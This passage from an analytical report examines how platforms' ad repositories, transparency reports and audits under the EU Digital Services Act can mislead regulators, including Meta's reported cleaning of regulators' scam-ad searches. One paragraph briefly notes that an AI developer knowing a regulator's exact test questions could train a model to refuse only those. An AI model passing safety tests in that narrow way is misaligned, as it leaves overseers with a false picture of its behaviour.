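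*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem on Meta's platforms by looking up ads by ID number. The ads came from German volunteers who had installed a browser extension from Who Targets Me, the group that noticed the 2019 outage in Britain. The researchers found 399 of 438 Instagram ads (91%) but only 181 of 351 Facebook ads (52%).

Differences in wording can't explain those gaps, and all the ads were less than a year old, so they shouldn't have expired. Facebook may have taken some of them down, in which case the repository was right to omit their content. But Instagram ads are in the same repository, and far fewer of them were missing. The extension collected data from the two platforms in different ways, which could account for some of the difference. Benzaamia and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

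Feed-to-archive checks mostly pick up ads that many people see, but an advertiser with something to hide may target very few. Better matching won't solve this sampling problem. Suppose an ad reaches 10,000 of a platform's 45 million users. If those users were a random selection, a panel of 1,000 volunteers would have only about a one in five chance of including any of them. The odds may be much worse in practice, because the advertiser chooses the audience and people who volunteer for panels are unusual. Browser extensions also miss ads in phone apps. A regulator could do better by drawing ads at random from a platform's own delivery records, if it could trust that those records were complete.

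### Repositories that are hard to use

A good result can go out of date quickly. X and Snapchat each scored 100 out of 100 in Mozilla's test. When NetLab UFRJ tried their repositories about two years later, both still formally existed, but X's export tool returned no data for any query and Snapchat's search produced no results.

The Austrian research institute ÖIAT found much the same at Snapchat in March 2026. Snapchat made large improvements in April, which ÖIAT's *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (May 2026) takes into account. The institute rated the repositories of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat on 13 criteria covering access, search and the information given for each ad, and looked up ads it had seen in the platforms' feeds. All four companies had a repository and an API, but none fully complied with Article 39. Meta came closest and Snapchat was furthest away, because ÖIAT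 still couldn't find most of the Snapchat ads it had seen.

The search tool in Google's repository works reliably, but users can search only by advertiser or web address. That is enough for checking on a known company but of little use for finding fake investment schemes, because users would need to know the fraudsters' names first. Mozilla complained about the lack of keyword search in 2024, six years after Google opened its archive. Meta and TikTok allow keyword searches, but ÖIAT reports that obvious search terms often failed on TikTok and that some ads disappeared from Meta's results after a time. ÖIAT also cites reporting that Meta deliberately removed scam ads to make them look rarer to outside examiners.

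The law hasn't solved the old problem of false payer names. All four repositories have fields for the payer and the beneficiary, but advertisers can type whatever they like in them. Google and Meta offer to verify advertisers' documents, though many advertisers can still run ads without verification. The public therefore can't rely on a field even if it is filled in for every ad. ÖIAT wants the Commission to make verification compulsory and to have the repositories compared regularly with the ads users see.

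TikTok and Google report an ad's reach only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 people. To get Google's figures for the whole EU, a researcher has to make 27 separate queries, one for each country.

The tests reached different conclusions about whether Meta discloses enough about targeting. Its repository gives the age, gender and location that the advertiser selected, which ÖIAT considers sufficient. Benzaamia and colleagues disagree because Meta also tells individual users that their interests are why they are seeing an ad, but omits this from the repository. On Instagram, 97% of those explanations referred to Meta's own inferences about the user, so the dispute is largely about whether a repository must also describe how the platform's software chose the audience. Article 39 mentions only the intended audience, but the law's preamble calls for both "targeting criteria and delivery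 criteria".

Google's repository may not correctly separate the advertiser's targeting choices from those made by Google's software. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube ad and targeted it only by location, choosing France, but left Google's automatic optimisation switched on. The repository then listed location, demographic information and "contextual signals" as the advertiser's choices, although the advertiser had selected only the first. Google's software may have added the other two, or they may not have been used. The researchers had to buy an ad to discover this, because only the buyer knows what the buyer selected.

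The Commission has since fined X, partly over its ad repository, and accepted binding commitments from TikTok. It is now gathering evidence for guidelines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026).

### Influencer ads that nobody declares

All these tests concern ads that the platform itself sells. The DSA defines an advertisement as a message that a platform presents in return for payment to promote it. Companies that hire influencers usually pay them rather than the platform, so their videos usually don't count as advertisements. According to Annabell's *DSA Audits*, a European Parliament committee pushed to bring influencer marketing under the law's transparency rules, but the final text left it out.

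Article 39 does cover some of these videos, because platforms must give users a way to declare that a post is commercial and must include declared posts in the repository. On TikTok, creators do this with a switch. If they leave it off, the video stays out of the repository, even if it is obviously an ad. Facebook's system for political ads also relied on self-reporting, but Facebook undertook to look for undeclared ads. This part of the DSA only requires platforms to provide the switch or something like it. X only expected users to add a hashtag such as #ad, and it passed its official audit on this point, as did the seven other platforms that Annabell compared.

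Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, measured how much advertising this leaves out. In December 2025 they ran pairs of automated TikTok accounts in Germany. The accounts in each pair shared an assigned interest, but one claimed to be 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each account watched TikTok for an hour a day over ten days, and liked and saved videos that matched its interest. An AI model then sorted the videos into ads sold by TikTok, declared commercial posts, undeclared commercial posts and everything else. The researchers dropped the accounts interested in politics because the model handled those videos poorly, leaving three pairs with interests in beauty, fitness and gaming.

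TikTok showed the three teenage accounts 265 commercial videos. It had sold 28 of them as ads, and creators had declared another 14. The remaining 223, or 84%, carried no label. So even if TikTok's repository had worked perfectly, it would have contained only 42 of these videos, about 16%.

That percentage comes from three new accounts in one country, and the beauty account alone supplied well over half the videos. When two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, each disagreed with the model's classification about one time in ten. The model also relied on signs such as discount codes and product endorsements, which don't prove that anyone paid the creator. But a European Commission investigation cited by Mozilla also suggests that disclosure is rare. It found that 97% of influencers posted commercial content and only 20% systematically disclosed it.

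The missing labels affect more than the archive. The DSA bans platforms from using profiling to show ads to children, and Solarova and colleagues found no consistent sign of such profiling in the few ads that TikTok had sold. But 204 of the 223 undeclared videos matched the teenager's assigned interest. TikTok's feed also selects ordinary videos by interest, so this doesn't necessarily mean it singled out commercial ones. The ban doesn't apply to the undeclared videos anyway, because they aren't legally ads.

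Solarova and colleagues propose defining an ad by its commercial purpose and requiring platforms to find and label undeclared ones. They argue that platforms should be able to detect these ads more accurately than the researchers' model did, because it used only publicly visible information. This approach would probably catch many videos with discount codes or shop links. It would work less well for a creator who praises a product without either, because TikTok may have no record of a brand's direct payment to the creator.

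## How Meta cleaned the searches regulators used to find scam ads

Regulators also use ad archives to look for fraud. In 2024, Facebook and Instagram users in Japan saw many ads for fake investments, often with celebrities' names and faces used without their consent. That June, the government asked large social networks in writing to deal with such ads, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Request for Responses to Spoofing-type "False Advertisements" on SNS and Other Platforms* (2024). Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library for scams themselves.

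Meta noticed that regulators were using these searches to find scam ads, and its staff began cleaning up the results. Reuters described the operation on 31 December 2025 in an investigation based on four years of internal documents from Meta's finance, legal, policy and safety departments. Interaksyon reprinted the investigation as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

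### How the cleaning worked

Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of all its advertisers, which would probably reduce fraud but also cost it revenue. One document called the regulators' searches a "simple test" of how well Meta was tackling scams. To do better on the test, staff went through three steps:

1. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the Ad Library.
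2. They ran the same searches themselves, again and again.
3. They deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Facebook and Instagram.

Within a few months, the staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Their memo cited an interview in which a prominent ruling-party legislator said fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not require verification, although Reuters doesn't show that the cleaning was the reason.

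According to the documents, Meta deleted scam ads to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff wrote of managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, meaning how common they appeared to be. Without this purpose, the deletions would hardly be objectionable, since regulators presumably wanted Meta to delete scam ads.

Meta then made the method part of what the documents call a "general global playbook", which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled a long list of keywords for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

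Meta also changed the Ad Library. Searches now showed only active ads by default, so scam ads that Meta had already blocked no longer appeared. Meta's systems also began to re-check every ad that came up in a new search, which gave the company a second chance to catch scams its filters had missed. This helps users but makes fraud harder to measure, because a search can now lead to the removal of the ads it finds. It might explain why some ads vanished from Meta's results during ÖIAT's tests. Managers had also proposed abolishing keyword search, but they dropped the idea because they expected regulators to object. Meta says it is not considering abolishing keyword search.

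### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that it was "disingenuous" to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading. Meta had removed the ads from its platforms too, so they could no longer defraud anyone. Stone argued that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, which was why staff regularly checked the library. Meta had also set worldwide targets for reducing scams, and user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

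The fall in user reports is the strongest part of this reply. Reports come from people who see ads in their feeds, so Meta could not have halved them by cleaning up a list of searches. But the number also depends on whether users think reporting is worth the trouble. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, an article about an earlier Reuters investigation, mentions an internal finding that in 2023 Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid scam reports from users. Some of those users may have stopped reporting. The decline probably reflects a real improvement, but it is hard to say how large.

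Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the search cleaning "regulatory theater". In his view, the library no longer accurately reflected the ads on Meta's platforms and instead showed the company giving itself a good grade.

### Why both accounts can be true

Stone and Abraham disagree less about the facts than about what an empty search result means. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' usual search terms bring up 2,000 of them. Another list of terms, which the regulators have never used, would bring up a different 2,000. Meta's staff find and delete every ad that the usual terms bring up, and nothing else changes.

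| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads found with the usual terms | 2,000 | 0 | −100% |
| Scam ads found with the unused terms | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Scam ads on the platform | 100,000 | 98,000 | −2% |

Meta could truthfully report that it had removed 2,000 scam ads and that fewer were now running. But a regulator who relied on the usual searches would think the scam ads were gone, when 98% of them remained. If the scammers then placed 2,000 new ads that avoided the known search terms, the platform would again have 100,000 scam ads and the searches would still find none.

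The more of the fraud the cleaned searches cover, the less misleading they are. If the usual terms had found 60,000 of the 100,000 ads, deleting those would have greatly reduced the fraud. Meta's staff picked the terms that Japanese users relied on to find scams, so the real share, which Reuters does not report, may have been well above 2%. Meta had also launched a broader enforcement drive in Japan, which may have reduced scams that the searches did not cover.

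According to Platformer, Meta had projected internally that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion. Meta said the true share was lower but did not provide another figure. Japanese officials would have learned much more from an estimate of the whole problem like this one, with the method behind it, than they could from their own searches.

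Meta could not lower police counts of fraud by cleaning searches. Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) reports in its proposals on deepfake scam ads, *ディープフェイク詐欺広告対策に関する提言* (2026), that police recorded 9,538 investment scams on social media in 2025, with losses of 127.5 billion yen, both up about 50% from 2024. Instagram was the most common starting point for the scams. By September 2026 the monthly number had fallen to 483, about 40% below the 2025 average, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026).

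The rise in 2025 makes it hard to believe that Japan's scam problem shrank as much as the search results did. But it doesn't show how many scam ads Meta was running. Only about 40% of these frauds began with an ad, and the rest began with direct messages, dating apps and other contacts. Many victims also don't report the fraud.

Japan's regulators have since asked Meta for better data, with limited success. Monitoring results from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *デジタル広告の流通を巡る諸課題への対応に関するモニタリング（令和７年度）結果* (2026), record that Meta gave its figures on rejected and removed ads only in confidence. In August 2026, Japanese authorities were still asking five large platforms to strengthen their identity checks, according to MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026).

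### How the playbook delayed compulsory verification

Search cleaning was part of a wider effort to delay advertiser verification. Meta's staff accepted that verification works. In 2022 they found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. But they estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 revenue. Meta therefore adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it.

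The playbook set out a timetable for a country that was likely to regulate:

- About a year before the expected rule, Meta should tell regulators that it would create a voluntary verification process, and ask for time to let it work.
- Six months later, it should require verification from "new and risky" advertisers.
- If the government made verification compulsory for everyone anyway, Meta should keep asking for an extension.

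A regulator could reasonably agree to each of these steps. A voluntary trial can reveal problems before a law makes them permanent, and it makes sense to start with the riskiest advertisers. But according to the documents, Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks, so it didn't need a year for technical reasons. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures. He also said that advertisers Meta considered verified supplied 70% of its revenue by the end of 2025. The share for 2024 was 55%, according to the documents.

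A Meta strategy document from November 2024 suggested going further by announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers, partly because Meta could then negotiate better with lawmakers and "set our own definitions of verification". Staff planned the announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it and then cancelled it. One document noted that the leadership had changed its mind but did not explain why.

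When Hong Kong's financial regulators were considering stricter measures against scams, Meta's staff helped them draft a voluntary alternative, an "anti-scam charter" that Google also signed. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have forced financial advertisers to verify their identity. The lobbyist wrote that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development".

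Lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate their victories, and the Hong Kong regulators said they had no power to impose verification themselves. Google said it had joined voluntarily after dealing directly with the regulators. Still, the lobbyist's description is evidence of how one company that signed the charter saw it. The public could easily have taken the charter for a new promise, but Meta privately thought it could comply without doing anything new.

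The delay has not worked in Thailand, one of the playbook's markets. Since 1 November 2026, the country has required social media platforms to verify advertisers before running their ads, according to the Thai news site PostToday (2026).

### Taiwan's fines, and the ads that moved abroad

Taiwan began much as Japan did. In 2023 it passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not fix the problem to the government's satisfaction. In 2024 Taiwan extended the verification requirement to all advertisers. Regulators told Meta it would have to pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran.

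Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would have been cheaper. Meta instead rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. It paid only about $590,000 in fines, for four violations in 2025, so it seems to have acted mainly because of the threat of larger ones.

According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the rate of investment scam ads fell by 96% over the year and that of ads impersonating someone fell by 94%. The Liberal Democratic Party, which checked with the Taiwanese authorities, says people's reports of scam ads fell from about 6,000 a week to between a few dozen and a few hundred after the rule took effect in May 2025.

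Verification accounts for only part of the fall in scam ads. In its own tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and opened a website where citizens could report fraud. Some scammers switched from ads to ordinary posts and single-page websites, so a count of ads alone overstates the fall in fraud.

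Others kept advertising but reached people in other countries. Advertisers on Meta can target several countries with the same ad, and when Meta stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its software showed them more often in the remaining countries. Meta therefore recovered much of the lost revenue, but it acknowledged in a March 2025 document that the harm would also move to those countries. Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification worldwide, it would largely be moving scams from one country to another.

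Reuters doesn't report how many ads moved, so it's unclear how much of Taiwan's gain was a loss for other countries. People in Taiwan did benefit, but a regulator who sees only one country's figures can't tell whether an ad has disappeared or moved to another country.

### The European Commission's preliminary finding

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect users from scam ads. The law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe scam advertising was and, for example, paid too little attention to AI-generated videos and images of public figures appearing to recommend an investment.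 The Commission says millions of deceptive ads were shown billions of times in the EU.

The Commission also found Meta's protective measures too weak. Meta had identified the risk in its own reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the first four annual assessments. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers, among other measures.

This finding is preliminary. Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to confirm it. The Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only if it confirms the finding. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads and removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the last year.

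The Commission's announcement doesn't mention the search cleaning, so it neither confirms nor refutes the Reuters report on that point. The Commission asked how many scam ads had reached users and whether the company's precautions had made a difference. Those are better questions for a regulator than how many scams a search turns up. The 159 million removals could reflect a shrinking problem or a growing one, because a platform with more scam ads has more to remove.

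### Checks that a company can predict

The Japanese regulators' test took little effort and anyone could repeat it. It was probably quite informative at first, but it became less so once Meta knew which searches the regulators used. This didn't require anyone at the company to falsify a record, because a team whose job is to reduce scams in certain searches will naturally work on those searches, even if most of the fraud is elsewhere.

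One remedy is for regulators to keep some of their searches secret and change them often. If the familiar terms find no scam ads but new ones still find many, as in the invented example, the regulator knows that the improvement is mostly limited to the familiar terms. Each new term is useful only until the company learns it. Because Meta re-checks the ads that searches bring up, the regulator should save the results of the first search.

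A random sample from the platform's delivery records or a comparison with volunteers' feeds would be a better check, because neither would depend on the company's search tool. Regulators could also require a record of deletions, as the EU already does for ad repositories. A burst of removals under a few popular search terms in that record would be a warning sign.

Taiwan's approach was harder to game because the penalty applied to every unverified scam ad, wherever it appeared. Citizens reported ads and a government system scanned the platform, so Meta could not know which ads the authorities would find, and its safest course was to verify every advertiser.

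The rules themselves can still be public. Taxpayers know what they owe without knowing whether the tax office will audit them this year. Similarly, an AI developer should know which dangerous abilities a regulator will test for, but not the exact questions. If it knew the questions, it could train a model to refuse only those, leaving it willing to answer the same requests when they are reworded.

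## Platform transparency reports compared with the EU's moderation database

Outsiders can see an ad while it is running, but they usually can't see the posts a platform has removed. They can still compare what the company tells different readers about those removals. Germany fined Facebook in 2019 based partly on such a comparison, and the DSA has since made these comparisons possible for every very large platform in the EU.

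### Germany's fine for an incomplete count

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to report twice a year on complaints about content that broke certain sections of the criminal code. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported 1,704 complaints. YouTube reported about 215,000 and Twitter about 265,000, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019).

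Facebook's number was so low partly because users could either flag a post for breaking Facebook's own rules or fill in a special NetzDG form. As Drabiniok (2019) explains in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, the form was hard to find, so people who wanted to report illegal content often used the ordinary flag. Those complaints weren't included in the NetzDG count, even though Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) acknowledges that the company's own standards often track German law.

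In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for a faulty report, out of a possible €5 million. It was the first fine on a social network under the law, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). The office complained that the report "lists only a fraction of complaints about illegal content", CNN (2019) reported. The office also found fault with Facebook's description of how it organised its complaint handling and what it told the people who complained.

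The gap between Facebook and its rivals suggested that Facebook's NetzDG report was incomplete, but it could also have arisen because different sites attract different posts. The office had better evidence in Facebook's Community Standards Enforcement Report, which covers breaches of the company's own rules. It concluded from discrepancies between the two reports that the NetzDG report was incomplete. The totals would never have matched exactly, because a post can break Facebook's rules without breaking German law, but the office only had to show that complaints were missing, not how many.

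Facebook disputed the finding and said the law was unclear. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Facebook announced an appeal "to get the clarity we need", but intended to drop it and make the necessary changes once it had resolved the issue with the authorities. The office told the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that the fine was still not legally final at the end of May 2020. It was still the only fine under the law, although the office had opened 32 cases about transparency reports.

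Facebook's next count was even lower. It reported about 500 complaints for the second half of 2018, compared with 256,462 at Twitter and 250,957 at YouTube, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Facebook published that count before the fine, so the count can't show whether the fine worked.

### Two records of the same decisions

The German regulator had to compare two reports that Facebook had written for different purposes. The DSA, by contrast, requires large platforms to report the same decisions twice. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it normally has to write a statement of reasons giving the grounds for the decision and whether software was involved. It must send each statement to the European Commission's public Transparency Database "without undue delay". Twice a year, it must also publish a transparency report with totals.

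If a platform removes 1,000 posts for breaking its rules, the database should gain 1,000 statements, and the total in the platform's next transparency report should include those 1,000 removals. Anyone can download both and compare them without the company's cooperation.

The statements don't include the posts, so the comparison can't show whether the platform was right to remove them. It can only show whether the company's two records agree. This is a modest requirement, and if a company doesn't meet it, readers have little reason to rely on either record.

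### Instagram's reports before the common template

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) checked whether the subtotals in each of Instagram's first four DSA reports added up, whether the reports agreed with the database, and whether the numbers made sense from one report to the next. The first report covered a period almost entirely before the database opened in September 2023, so only the later three can be fairly compared with it on account terminations.

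| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.36 million | 9.04 million | −41% |
| Third | 17.99 million | 12.56 million | −30% |
| Fourth | 18.46 million | 23.72 million | +28% |

Over the three periods together, the database holds about 13% fewer terminations than the reports, but the gap changes direction between periods. If Instagram had only failed to file some statements, the database would have held fewer terminations in every period. Late filing could explain the change, with some statements landing in the following period, but the study doesn't establish that. Instagram also used different terms, "account terminations" in its reports and "account restrictions" in the database, and these may not cover the same actions.

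According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Meta acknowledged in its 2024 risk assessment that its internal metrics did not always match the DSA's templates. Meta had also generated some of the database entries afterwards from logs, instead of taking them directly from its moderation system.

Instagram's first report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the categories it listed, such as hate speech and nudity, added up to only 4.9 million. The other 71.4 million were "other violations", so readers could not learn why Instagram had removed 94% of the content, though the arithmetic may have been correct. The second report added a spam category, which accounted for 29.6 million of 37 million removals, so much of the unexplained total in the first report was probably spam too. By the fourth report, nearly all removals were in a named category.

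Total removals fell to 6.8 million in the fourth report, and Instagram did not explain why. Almost all of the drop between the second and third reports was in spam. Spammers may have posted less, Instagram may have caught less, or it may have changed how it counted. A regulator would react very differently to each of these, and Instagram could have said in one sentence which it was.

### Eight platforms in the second half of 2025

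In July 2025 the Commission made a common template compulsory for transparency reports and adjusted the database's categories to match. The first reports to use the template cover the second half of that year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports with all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms sent to the database in the same six months.

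The table separates own-initiative actions, in which the platform enforces its own rules without a legal notice from outside, from actions the platform takes after a person or organisation notifies it of content they consider illegal.

| Platform | Own initiative, database | Own initiative, report | After a notice, database | After a notice, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
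| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| X | none | 20.87 million | none | 388,095 |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |
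| YouTube ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | – | – |

For some platforms, the transparency reports and the database agree well. Facebook's two counts of own-initiative decisions differ by about 7%, Instagram's by 5% and those for YouTube's ads by less than 2%. Platforms handling tens of millions of decisions can evidently make the two roughly agree, so the much larger gaps elsewhere aren't an unavoidable result of volume.

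YouTube's transparency report lists 176 times as many own-initiative actions on user content as the EU's moderation database. LinkedIn's and Snapchat's reports each list more than 25 times as many as the database. TikTok's ratio is lower, but its gap is 89.5 million actions, about three times YouTube's gap.

The notices at Snapchat and LinkedIn differ in the opposite direction. Snapchat attributed nearly 1.8 million actions to notices in the database and fewer than 3,000 in its report. Perhaps it treated ordinary user complaints as legal notices in the database but not in the report, much as Facebook's count in Germany depended on which of two routes a complaint came through. Relabelling can't explain everything, though, because Snapchat's statements of every kind total 2.45 million, far short of the 19.79 million own-initiative actions in its report. LinkedIn's total of 0.18 million statements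 also falls far short of the own-initiative actions it reported.

X's notices are missing from the database partly because of how X labeled its statements. It sent about 220,000, all on illegal content, but didn't specify what kind of notice had prompted them. The missing own-initiative actions are more serious. X's report lists 20.87 million actions on content that broke only its own rules, but X has never sent the database a statement about such an action.

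### What could explain the gaps

A mismatch between the two records doesn't prove that either is wrong. If a platform closes an account that had posted 500 videos, it could defensibly send one statement to the database and count 501 actions in its transparency report. The DSA also exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk from the duty to give reasons, so a platform can remove such spam without creating a statement.

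These possibilities make YouTube's gap less damning. If YouTube's report is right and all the actions required statements, nearly 30 million statements are missing. If the database is right, the report greatly overstates YouTube's moderation. If YouTube counted different things, both records could be accurate, but a reader who relied on either one would badly misjudge how much YouTube moderates. X's gap is harder to explain innocently, because spam is unlikely to account for all 20.87 million of its actions.

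Late filing is another possible explanation for the gaps. Trujillo and colleagues found a median delay of 30.9 days between X's decisions and its statements, and 52 days on which X sent nothing. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days. Statements about December decisions may therefore have arrived in January, too late for the study, although late statements from June would have partly offset them. A delay of two or three weeks in a six-month period probably can't explain why the database is short by a third for TikTok. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the same day and still had some of the widest gaps.

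The platforms' explanations mostly concern how they classify content. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they record a post that breaks both the law and their rules as a rule breach. Snapchat and TikTok say they base all their own-initiative actions on their rules, although TikTok sent more than a hundred statements that cited illegality. X says illegality is never its reason for acting on its own initiative. These explanations don't account for the differences in the totals for rule breaches.

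Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare its transparency report and its statements to the database, because the report was much more detailed and consistent. That is plausible, but they could not see how X works internally. Across the eight platforms, they judged the database generally less complete than the reports.

### Errors that matching totals can hide

Pinterest's own-initiative totals differ by only 9% between its report and the database, but the two sources differ on how Pinterest made the decisions. In almost all its statements to the database, Pinterest recorded that people found the content and that software played only a partial role in the decision. In its report, Pinterest attributed a very high share of the actions to software alone. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark any statement in the database as fully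 automated.

The database also contains entries that are hard to believe in themselves, a problem that comparing totals alone would not reveal. X labelled almost all its statements as concerning synthetic media, a category for artificially generated content, and only a few dozen as text. It also claimed to have made practically all the decisions without software, on the same day users posted the content.

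A company can also omit an action from both records or repeat a mistake in both. Comparing the records won't reveal this, but outside facts sometimes will. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of about 18 million people. Even after Trujillo and colleagues allowed for 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month, the figure was 65% too high. Google, which owns YouTube, blamed a lack of precise guidance from the EU and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. But the figures were for signed-in users, which should reduce double counting.

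YouTube reported stranger figures for its moderation software. The reported recall for user content was 0.0015, which would mean the software caught 15 of every 10,000 items that broke the rules. For ads, the recall was 0.9996. YouTube also reported an accuracy (the share of all items the software classified correctly) of 98.9% for user content, and a precision of 86%.

These figures sound contradictory, but they can all be true. Suppose the software examines a million items and about 10,800 of them break the rules:

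- It correctly flags 16 of the rule-breaking items and misses the other 10,784 or so.
- It wrongly flags about three of the harmless items.
- It correctly leaves almost all of the 989,200 harmless items alone.

The software then classifies 98.9% of the items correctly, because nearly all of them are harmless, even though it has found almost none of the violations. A company could therefore advertise 98.9% accuracy for software that is close to useless. YouTube's software may not be this bad, since YouTube may have calculated recall on an unusual basis or made a mistake, and outsiders can't tell without the underlying data. Facebook's reported accuracy rounds to 100%, while its recall is 52%.

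Facebook reported lower recall than most of the other platforms, which reported values above 0.9. Facebook's software may be worse, or the company may have searched harder for what the software missed. A regulator who ranked the platforms by recall alone could therefore reward the company that searched least carefully.

### What the common template fixed

The template made the two records much easier to compare. Researchers had previously cross-checked reports and statements by hand because each company arranged its report differently. With common categories and machine-readable files, Trujillo and colleagues could automate most of the comparison and run the same tests on every platform.

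The companies didn't always follow the instructions. The template calls for the accuracy of their software by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave it by country, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content. YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the template called for user numbers. X reported more English-proficient moderators than it had moderators in total.

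An automated check could catch errors like these before publication, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend making one compulsory. It would have rejected YouTube's link and X's impossible staff count, but it would have accepted YouTube's figure of 29.95 million actions because that is a valid number.

Fixing the larger gaps requires agreement on what to count. Two companies can each apply their own reading of "solely automated" correctly and still report figures that shouldn't be compared. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define such terms more precisely and to allow controlled exceptions where a template doesn't suit a service. A platform that can't sort posts by language, for example, would then have a recognised way to report something else.

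Sekwenz and colleagues suggest making platforms reconcile the two records, as accountants reconcile a company's books with its bank statement. YouTube would start with the 29.95 million actions in its report, subtract actions against spam that needed no statement, adjust for closed accounts and late filings, and check whether the result matched the 0.17 million in the database. Any remaining difference would be either an error or a missing statement, and the regulator would know how many decisions to ask about.

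## Hired auditors and independent researchers

A platform's two records can agree and still be wrong, so someone has to check them against other evidence. A hired auditor is a firm that the platform chooses and pays, and it can see internal data and question staff. Academics, journalists and campaigners choose their own questions, but they can use only what they observe from outside or what the platform agrees to share.

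### EY's assessment of Meta's enforcement figures

In August 2020 Facebook promised an independent assessment of its Community Standards Enforcement Report, and Meta published the result in May 2022. In Meta's announcement, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Sarang wrote, "No company should grade its own homework." Meta chose the accounting firm EY, gave it the data it asked for and let it question dozens of employees.

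Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) includes EY's opinion on the report's five metrics for the last quarter of 2021 and on the internal controls over them, the procedures meant to prevent mistakes. EY followed the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which call for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. EY's staff inspected records, recalculated figures and interviewed the people responsible. EY concluded that the figures were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

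EY expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had identified and labelled rule-breaking posts correctly. This matters most for prevalence, which Meta estimates by having reviewers label a sample of content views. If they label three of 10,000 views as hate speech, the estimated prevalence is 0.03%, the top of the range Meta gave for Facebook that quarter. If they overlooked another six, the true figure is 0.09%, but an auditor who recalculates 3 ÷ 10,000 will find no error. Meta has at least two people label each view and a third settle disagreements, which should reduce labelling mistakes.

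EY also left the definitions to Meta. When Facebook removes a post with four photos, for example, Meta counts five pieces of content. The assessment is good evidence that Meta calculated its figures correctly under its own rules for one quarter.

### The yearly audits under the DSA

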